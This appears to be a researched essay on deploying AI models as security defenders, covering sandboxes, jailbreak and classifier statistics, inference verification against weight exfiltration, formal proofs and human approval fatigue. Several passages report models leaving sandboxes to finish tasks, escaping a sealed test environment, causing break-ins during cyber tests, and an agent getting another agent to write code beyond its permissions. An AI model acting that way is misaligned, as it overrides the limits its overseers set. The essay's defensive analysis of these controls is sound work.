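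None of the three policies appears to set a numerical reliability requirement for a model used as a guard. OpenAI comes closest, because it must choose a metric and a threshold for each safeguard against severe harm. Its examples include monitors that catch harmful actions "with a high recall rate" when red-teamers play a hostile agent, but the framework doesn't specify the rate. Anthropic set a clear target for its internal red-teaming, which had to outperform its bug bounty participants, but its "eyes on everything" goal includes no minimum detection rate.

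Companies have some reason not to set a numerical limit on the share of attacks a model may miss. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a team would have to stage about 300 independent attacks and see it catch every one. For 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. But with a rough limit for each type of alert, the team would still know when to stop handing over work, which no policy currently specifies.

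This gap will matter more as models take over more of the work. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It hopes that monitoring, alignment and security will then improve along with the models. But models would also be carrying out many of the controls the framework requires, such as watching logs and checking code. A weak triage model below every threshold could let someone steal the weights of a model above them.

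Such a model might never go through the tests that the thresholds depend on. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies build some models only for internal jobs, including monitoring other models, and may never evaluate them for dangerous abilities. It proposes that companies list all their internal models and assess each one's capability and access to internal systems. This would bring defending models into the policies, but mainly to address the risk that someone steals them or that they turn against the company. The company would still have to measure separately how many attacks these models miss.

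## Which safeguards keep working as models improve?

The damage from a missed attack depends on what the attacker can reach afterwards, and the same goes for any other failure of a defending model. In May 2026 Anthropic split the risk of using an agent into two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage they could do. By May, Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which Anthropic would have rejected a year earlier.

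### Rarer failures, greater damage

If each failure does as much damage as the agent's access allows, then

expected harm = chance of failure × possible damage.

The table applies this to an imaginary company that replaces its agent with a better one and gives the new agent more access.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful failure per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Possible damage per failure | $1,000 | $100,000 |
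| Expected harm per task | $1 | $10 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Expected harm in 10,000 tasks | $10,000 | $100,000 |

If failures become ten times rarer but each can do a hundred times more damage, the expected harm rises tenfold. Staff may well believe safety has improved, because they now deal with one accident for every ten they used to handle.

To bring the expected loss back to $1 per task, the company could make failures ten times rarer or limit the damage from each failure to $10,000. The limit is easier to check. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, the company would have to watch about 300,000 tasks without seeing a failure. To find out what the agent can reach, the company can start with a list of the agent's permissions. That list can miss what the agent can do through other agents. Anthropic's incident agent had no permission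 to write code, but it got another agent to write a fix.

The formula treats one theft of model weights as equivalent to many small accidents, but a company can recover from the accidents and cannot undo the theft. It also treats the two factors as separate, even though a more capable model can do more damage with the same access.

A low failure rate can therefore be poor reassurance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber tests and found that six, about one in 23,500, had led to the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Most of the other runs presumably had no route to the internet, so the rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave with internet access.

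### Limits on what an agent can reach

The most direct way to limit damage is to run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment that contains only what the task needs. If the sandbox contains no passwords, the agent cannot leak any, whether an attacker has misled it, a user has been careless, or the agent is overreaching. Training the agent to protect passwords works only as long as it follows that training. After the February exercise in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic concluded that the only things that would have helped were such limits as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

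These limits apply whatever the model intends, but how well they work depends on how capable it is. Anthropic observes that better models make fewer mistakes but are also more able to find ways out that nobody thought to block. Some Claude models have left a sandbox to finish an ordinary task, and OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

In Anthropic's experience, the parts that a company builds itself tend to fail first. Its products rely on standard isolation software that attackers have been trying to break for years, and this software held. But a filter that Anthropic had written for Cowork, its agent for office work, failed. The filter let the agent connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to send a user's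 documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the documents through because the address was on its list. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

Approving an address in effect approved everything anyone could do there. Standard software only has to keep two environments apart, which is easier than separating good traffic from bad, as the custom filter had to do. A similar mistake affected Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking users whether they trusted the project. Three of the flaws that outsiders reported to Anthropic by January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything.

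The security record of standard software may be a weaker guarantee than it used to be, because it mainly shows what human attackers failed to break. Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system. Defenders can use the same ability. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. In August, it reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though without compromising anything outside them.

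Wrong settings caused the July incidents. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the agent as it works. It also wants the instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds a connection can take the second wording as evidence that nothing around it is real.

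### What isolation costs

Isolation can hide an agent from the people monitoring it. Anthropic's Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Customers' security teams found that their monitoring software could not track activity inside it. Anthropic lets them retrieve records of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. A company that isolated its triage agent this way would limit the damage the agent could do, but would take longer to learn that something had gone wrong.

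The virtual machine also made the product less reliable, because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept the code that the agent executes inside it, a change it considers a minimal loss of security. Isolation can also save users work. A sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, since the agent could do more without anyone checking.

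A whole company is harder to isolate than one product. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its completed safety targets, the company set out to build a small copy of its main research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and only a few limited connections to the outside. In May, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It also postponed the project's first phase from May to September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements.

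In October Anthropic reported that the prototype existed. Staff had tried real types of work in it to see how much productivity they would lose, but the company has not published the result. Anthropic had largely set aside the physical security in the original plan. It now plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is probably easier than isolating research, because a finished model needs only a narrow channel for questions and answers, while researchers constantly bring in new code and data.

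Ordinary hardening also takes a lot of engineering time. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, and its product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

A defending agent cannot be fully isolated, because it has to read logs from across the company, but the company can let it read without letting it act on everything it sees. A triage agent that can read widely but can only label alerts cannot delete jobs or lock accounts, however badly it misjudges the evidence. The company still has to protect the data the agent reads and deal with wrong labels.

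### Refusals and classifiers

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Attackers usually respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five.

Part of that improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra's system card describes fixed jailbreak tests in which other models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adjusted their approach over a long conversation.

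A refusal rate of 91.5% would be far too low if refusals were the only safeguard. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made thirty attempts would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers. Some monitor the model's internal activity, as in OpenAI's work with Astra, and pause a suspicious answer until a second check decides whether to block it. Others sort conversations by topic and pass the risky ones to a slower model that reasons about them. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

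OpenAI has to retrain its classifiers of internal activity for each model, because the patterns they detect differ between models. More capable models also don't automatically resist jailbreaks better. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credited the improvements in resistance to investment by developers. Safeguards are stronger where developers have put in that effort. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took experts five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

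Investment in safeguards has made jailbreaking models take much longer, but has not prevented it. AISI needed about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as it had needed for another released six months earlier, and still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In 2026 its testers found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

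Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and CybersecAsia reports that US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought it back with an updated classifier that it said blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known attack and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others, but the episode shows an advantage of classifiers, which a developer can replace without retraining the model.

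Classifiers can also stop a model's own misaligned actions. Anthropic built one for Claude Code, partly because people tire of approving every action. It catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent goes beyond its task, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them go beyond its task, the classifier would stop about eight of those 10 and block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic recommends it only as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

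All these safeguards hinder security work. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a flaw and 7.4% of red-teaming tasks. With the looser settings that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, it completed 92% of the demonstration tasks and 76.9% of the red-teaming tasks. A defending model needs the looser settings to be useful, so refusals and classifiers protect a company least from the model that defends it. The company has to rely more on access limits for that model.

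Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before acting, but OpenAI reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable as models improve.

### Red-teaming by machine

Better models can also improve the tests of refusals and classifiers. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system met its goal early and matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had set the goal in February with only "moderate confidence" of success, and hoped the method would eventually keep it ahead of state-backed attackers.

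The result is impressive but narrower than 24 separate wins, because the comparisons reuse the same eight questions and all concern biological weapons. Anthropic also judged the contest itself and has not yet published the detailed account it promised. The system provides no direct evidence of how well the company could test a triage agent, although the same approach should work wherever software can immediately check whether an attack has succeeded.

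A red team that keeps winning helps the company only once the company fixes the weaknesses the team finds. While testing Astra, OpenAI ran automated searches that found new jailbreaks for getting help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

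Attackers can automate too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The developer still has some advantages: OpenAI's red-teamers could work before the release, and unlike outsiders they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards. These advantages last only while the developer keeps testing, because a system that was hard to break in September may be easy for attackers' models to break the following spring.

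### Checking which model produced an answer

An intruder who controls a company's servers could replace the defending model with an altered one that ignores certain attacks. Running a finished model is called inference, and inference verification is meant to detect such a swap by checking that an answer came from the intended weights.

The simplest check is to run the same question through a trusted copy and compare the answers, but models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. They choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between computers add variation. In one experiment, researchers turned off the deliberate randomness, put the same question to a model 1,000 times and still got 80 different answers.

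Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with the deliberate randomness by giving the server and the trusted copy the same seed, a number from which a computer generates its random choices. Each possible token then gets a score that combines the model's own rating with the shared random numbers, and the model picks the highest. For each token, the checker calculates

divergence = highest score in the trusted copy − the trusted copy's score for the token that the server chose.

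Suppose a triage agent is labeling an alert, and the trusted copy gives "malicious" the highest score, 7.31. If the server also output "malicious", the divergence is zero. If the server output "harmless" and the trusted copy scores that word at 7.30, the divergence is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the trusted copy scores "harmless" at 4.10, the divergence is 3.21, and something is probably wrong. The checker averages over many tokens before it raises an alarm.

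In practice, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a server was running a heavily compressed version of the model. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the server and the checker used different chips. The trusted copy can process a finished answer several times faster than a server can generate one, and a company can check just a sample of answers.

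The same check makes it harder to steal weights by hiding them in a model's ordinary answers, since any hidden message requires some unexpected tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic under their version (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one, by which time the model might be worth much less. They tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the likely targets.

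In October Anthropic reported a prototype that checks answers from its production systems against a specific set of weights. While building it, the company also began to sign all of its internal model traffic with a cryptographic mark that reveals later changes. The signing has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch", which is encouraging, but nobody has yet reported how it performs against an intruder who is trying to avoid detection. Catching ordinary faults may justify the expense anyway. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks.

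A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would give stronger assurance, but it has been far too slow. One system needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a small model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) splits the computation into pieces and proves a sample of them, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Anthropic no longer calls the project "provable inference", its original name, because it thinks several methods could give enough assurance.

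Greater capability does little to weaken inference verification, because the method checks only which model an answer came from. Its main limit is that it can't catch bad answers from the right model. If someone planted a hidden behavior during training, the trusted copy used for comparison has it too, so the answers match. They also match when planted text leads the right model to close the wrong alert.

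### Proofs that software meets its specification

Formal verification, which Brockman hopes will favour defenders, used to be too laborious for most software. A person or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean or Coq, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that this suits language models well, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and the kernel rejects the model's mistakes.

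Models have become very good at software verification. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core, the intermediate statements on which larger proofs depend, without human help. It also proved 217 lemmas about widely used parts of the Rust programming language.

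Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean language, gives an example of what such a proof covers. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a common compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the result fits within a set size limit. This holds for every possible input, which testing could not establish. The proof does not cover how long the program takes or what happens when someone supplies a damaged file.

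In 105 million test runs, lean-zip, an AI-verified compression program, had no memory faults in its own code, according to a post quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The tester found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One could crash the program, and kirancodes.me traces it to the part that reads incoming files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and that the proofs assume is correct.

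The checking tools can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The trick relied on an option that makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel, and Lean lists this dependency for anyone who looks. The Lean team merged a first fix about three hours after the report and a second five days later. A model rewarded for accepted proofs might also stumble on such a flaw, so it makes sense to check important proofs with several independently written kernels, which already exist.

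Better models make proofs easier to write without making the kernel more likely to accept a wrong one, and few other safeguards have this advantage. The parts that companies build themselves are good candidates for proof, because they fail first and are often small. But a proof would not have prevented the failure of Anthropic's Cowork filter, because the filter already met a natural specification, "connect only to approved addresses". People, or models that people check, still have to work out what the filter should do.

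Proofs help even less with the defending model's own judgment, because nobody can write a specification that separates every real attack from every harmless sign-in. Engineers can still specify that no agent may disable an account without a second approval, and prove that the software enforces this.

### How the safeguards compare

Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. If a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and a sandbox fails to contain one in a thousand of those, only 0.017% get past both, provided the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because a model able to find a gap in the sandbox may also be better than average at getting past the classifier. A company should therefore combine safeguards that depend on different things.

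| Safeguard | What it depends on | What changes as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and isolation | Correct settings, and isolation software without usable flaws | Still limit damage whatever the model intends, but better models find more gaps, and can help close them |
| Trained refusals | How much the developer invests in training against jailbreaks | Improve only with continued effort, and each failure can do more harm |
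| Classifiers | Good examples of misuse, and sometimes a version made for each model | Need regular updates or retraining, and interrupt some legitimate security work |
| Automated red-teaming | Computing power, inside knowledge, and prompt repairs | Gets stronger, for attackers as well as developers |
| Inference verification | A trusted copy of the weights, and known random choices | Changes little, though larger models cost more to check |
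| Machine-checked proofs | The right specification, a sound checker, and reliable software around the proved part | Become cheaper and cover more code, but cannot correct a mistaken specification |

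## Which decisions should people keep?

The simplest rule would be for a person to approve everything a defending model does, but people may review requests less carefully when there are many. Anthropic's Claude Code started with a version of this rule. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users tired of the requests within weeks. Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

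### Why people stop reading the requests

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of how well people review requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

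The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, though part of it may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was about to make the classifier its default. An engineer guarding a live system would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

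In one condition of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users had approved 133 of the 148 actions that agents carried out beyond their task. Users may not see the harm in a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request may show only a routine command that starts a harmful script.

Reviewers' attention is a bigger obstacle than cost to having people check every action a defending model takes. CLUE, Anthropic's triage system, made about 27,000 tool calls in a month. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 225 hours, which a large company could afford. But it would add about twelve minutes to an investigation that now takes three or four, and somebody would have to judge nearly 1,300 requests every working day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited budget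 and shows that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe, because the reviewer approves the one malicious request out of habit. This result comes from a calculation rather than a study of real reviewers, but attackers could exploit the effect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

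It helps to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%. People also seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but only 3% of individual requests. They presumably reject many of those plans over taste, not danger, but the rejections still show that someone read the plan.

### Sorting decisions and widening them gradually

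Companies try to save human attention for the decisions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software forbids some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For example, a triage agent might be allowed to read logs but not delete them, and have to ask before disabling an account. The software blocks harmless work if the categories are too coarse, but categories that are too fine take a lot of work to maintain.

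Clinton writes that Anthropic applies the same idea to code, sorting it by risk and requiring human approval for the most critical parts. Claude can approve changes to the rest, but each new reviewing agent must first pass its trial period and withstand the security team's attempts to fool it. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. The logs go to the system that monitors for insider threats, which raises an alert if an agent behaves unusually.

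Planted changes could also test the human approvers. The experiment with the 1,053 testers did this by including one fake request in each session. A security team could do the same with its own staff to measure how much they catch, and it might keep them more alert.

OpenAI took a similar path with its Defense Factory, starting with small batches that people reviewed and removing manual steps as the results improved. It decided separately how much work to give the agents and how much power to give them to make changes. These decisions carry different risks. Having an agent label 10,000 alerts instead of 100 mostly multiplies errors that the company has already measured, but letting it close alerts means the same errors can do new kinds of damage.

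The distinction between labeling an alert and closing it is useful, but it can disappear as the number of alerts grows. When an agent labels 100 alerts a day, an analyst can reread them all. When it labels 10,000, the analyst will open only those marked as dangerous, so labeling an alert "harmless" effectively closes it, even though nobody has changed the agent's permissions. A company that gives an agent more work should therefore check whether people still read the results.

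### How many approvals must people check?

If a share *p* of automated approvals is bad, and reviewers recognise a bad one with probability *d* when they see it, then

chance of finding at least one in *n* checks = 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3 / (*p* × *d*). The table assumes that one approval in a thousand is bad.

| Share of bad approvals that reviewers recognise | Approvals they must check |
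|---|---|
| 100% | about 3,000 |
| 50% | about 6,000 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | about 22,000 |

Suppose models approve 1,000 changes a day, about one of which is bad, and people check 5% of the approvals at random. Even perfect reviewers would need 60 days to check 3,000 approvals, which would give them a 95% chance of finding a bad one. By then the models would have made about 60 bad approvals, and the reviewers would have seen about three. Reviewers who recognised only 13.6% of the bad ones would need more than a year to have the same chance. Sampling can reveal that a reviewing agent has a problem, but it cannot stop most of the bad changes.

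Risk-weighted sampling helps reviewers find bad approvals faster. If 100 of 100,000 approvals are bad, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 the company considers riskiest, then one in 125 of the riskiest approvals is bad. Reviewers who recognize every bad approval they check would need to check only about 375 from this group for a 95% chance of finding one.

The gain depends on accurate risk scores. If only five of the 100 bad approvals were in the high-risk group, reviewers who looked only there would have to check about 6,000, twice as many as with a random sample. This could easily happen if the same model approved changes and scored their risk, because a model that misunderstands a change will probably misjudge both whether to approve it and how risky it is. An attacker can also disguise a malicious change as a minor one. And some serious flaws look unimportant, like the internal results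 page that didn't check whether a visitor belonged to the project.

A risk-weighted sample also gives a misleading error rate. In the first example, reviewers would find that 0.8% of the approvals they checked were bad, eight times the rate for all approvals. The company can correct for this only if it also samples the low-risk group, so it should choose part of every sample at random. Something other than the approving model should assign the risk scores.

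### Should a model respond to attacks on its own?

Checking approvals afterwards works for mistakes that a company can reverse in time. During an attack, the company may not have enough time, which is the main argument for letting models respond without waiting for a person. The fastest AI attack on the simulated Zero Energy network took a little over five hours, short enough to finish overnight. Brockman wants OpenAI to detect and respond to security problems "at machine speed".

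Without an automatic response, an alert often gets no response. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two thirds of security operations teams cannot keep up with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

Practitioners disagree about how risky automated actions are. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst argued that delay is more dangerous than a mistake, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. A manager warned that wrongly isolating a critical server or blocking a partner would disrupt the business. The same manager had seen a model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night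 look like data theft. If that model had been able to cut connections, it could have stopped the backups, and the company might not have noticed until it needed them.

Both sides can be right, because they have different actions in mind. If a wrong response costs *C* and a right one prevents damage *D*, then acting immediately pays off when

chance that the attack is real > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If wrongly locking an account costs $100 and locking it during an attack prevents $50,000 of damage, the company should lock the account even if the chance of an attack is only 0.2%. If wrongly isolating a server costs $500,000 and isolating it during an attack prevents $1 million of damage, the company should isolate the server only if the chance of an attack is above one in three.

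The formula doesn't account for false alarms that an attacker causes deliberately. If software locks every account that shows suspicious sign-ins, an outsider who knows the security team's usernames could lock the whole team out just before an attack. An automatic response therefore needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong. For example, the software could lock at most five accounts an hour, unlock them after a fixed time unless a person extends the lock, and never lock out everyone on call.

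A company can also change what happens when nobody decides. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, people still decide, but if they hesitate, the activity now pauses instead of continuing.

Analysts may not like such mixed arrangements. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either done entirely by people or fully automated. Blame may be part of the reason. *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that half of respondents to a survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake causes a security failure. An analyst with only seconds to veto a model's action would take the blame despite having little control.

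### What happens to the people who check

Keeping a decision with a person achieves little if the person just agrees with whatever the model says. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, can lead people to follow wrong advice or, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. In security, the typical example is an alert that was wrongly closed.

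For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security centre and built an assistant that collects evidence and drafts a report but cannot change anything. Six experienced analysts used it in their work on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They reused its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, so they did not simply copy its conclusions.

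However, the analysts' corrections almost always made the assistant's verdicts less serious. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. They also closed as benign 26 of the 40 alerts it called uncertain and 7 of the 30 it called malicious. They reached a more serious verdict than the assistant in only two cases. They often had good reason to downgrade an alert, since 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed came from a kind of network connection that is common among students. But nobody independently rechecked the alerts, so the study cannot show whether any of the 38 was a missed attack.

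The analysts also deleted the assistant's statements of doubt from 26 reports. A colleague who later reads one of these reports sees only a firm conclusion, and a model trained on it would learn to be more certain than the evidence justified.

Analysts became willing to use the assistant when it gave them evidence they could check quickly. They used it on only three alerts in the first four weeks. They used it on the other 105 after the researchers had it attach screenshots of its sources, which the text-only model could not have invented.

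People can also be too suspicious of AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 participants, most of them students, chose between fixes for security flaws. Some abandoned their first choice when they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of its technical merit. A company can reduce this bias by hiding whether a person or a model wrote a patch. It can reduce excessive trust by asking people to decide before they see the model's answer, a method that *Trusting the Tool* lists as effective. Analysts could do this for a random sample of alerts, which would also provide an independent check on the model.

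The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an argument from 1983, the "irony of automation", to AI agents. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. In the best-known measurement, experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.

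No comparable measurement of security analysts seems to exist. The analysts Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, and one expected a generation of analysts who could not work without the model. Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* reports that the research firm Gartner expects 75% of security operations teams to lose basic skills by 2030, but this is a prediction, not a finding. Such a loss is still plausible, because new analysts used to learn by investigating ordinary alerts, and models now do most of that work.

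### Four tests for giving a model more authority

The evidence suggests four tests a company could apply before letting a model make a decision alone. Can people reverse the decision before it does serious harm? How much damage could the decision do at worst, including through other agents? How many attacks does the model miss at this task? Could the company carry on without the model? The table applies the first two tests to some typical decisions.

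| Decision | Can people reverse it in time? | Possible damage | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an exact duplicate of an open alert | Yes | Small | Automatic, with random checks |
| Lock one ordinary account for an hour | Yes | Small, unless it happens to many accounts | Automatic, with a cap |
| Close an alert as harmless | Only if someone notices | Up to a full break-in | Automatic only for types of alert with a measured miss rate |
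| Isolate a production server | Yes, but not the lost business | Large | A person decides, except in cases agreed in advance |
| Widen a model's own access or switch off its logs | Perhaps not | Very large | A person decides |
| Accept a known risk or tell customers about a break-in | No | Large | A person decides |

People should keep control of a model's access and logs because every other check depends on them. Models are also still poor at judging what someone has authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines overreaching actions that Anthropic's classifier let through. In most of these cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some code, for example, does not give permission to overwrite its history. Despite the classifier's results against human testers, Anthropic recommends that people review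 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A company has to measure a model's miss rate on known attacks and compare it with what people achieve now. If analysts open only half of all alerts and recognise 95% of the attacks among them, they miss more than half of the attacks that raise an alert. A model that misses 5% would be a large improvement. But the evidence has to be strong enough for the decision. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested triage agents on 1,247 alerts, including 225 attacks. Even an agent that caught all 225 could have a true miss rate of about 1.3%. The study also found that agents often dismissed attacks when their searches had returned no records. A company could therefore forbid an agent to close an alert when its searches return nothing, whatever confidence it reports.

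The last test is easy to neglect while everything works. A model can become unavailable at short notice, as Claude Fable 5 did when export controls led to its temporary shutdown, and a developer may have to withdraw its own defending model after discovering a flaw in it. CLUE's monthly work would take nearly twelve full-time analysts, so Anthropic's team could not simply take over all of it. A company needs a list of the alerts people would handle first, a second model it has already tested, and practice. Once a quarter, the team could work for a day without the model, on a mixture of real alerts and staged attacks. If the team catches fewer of the staged attacks each time, it is losing the skill it needs to check the model, and the company should stop handing over decisions until the results recover.
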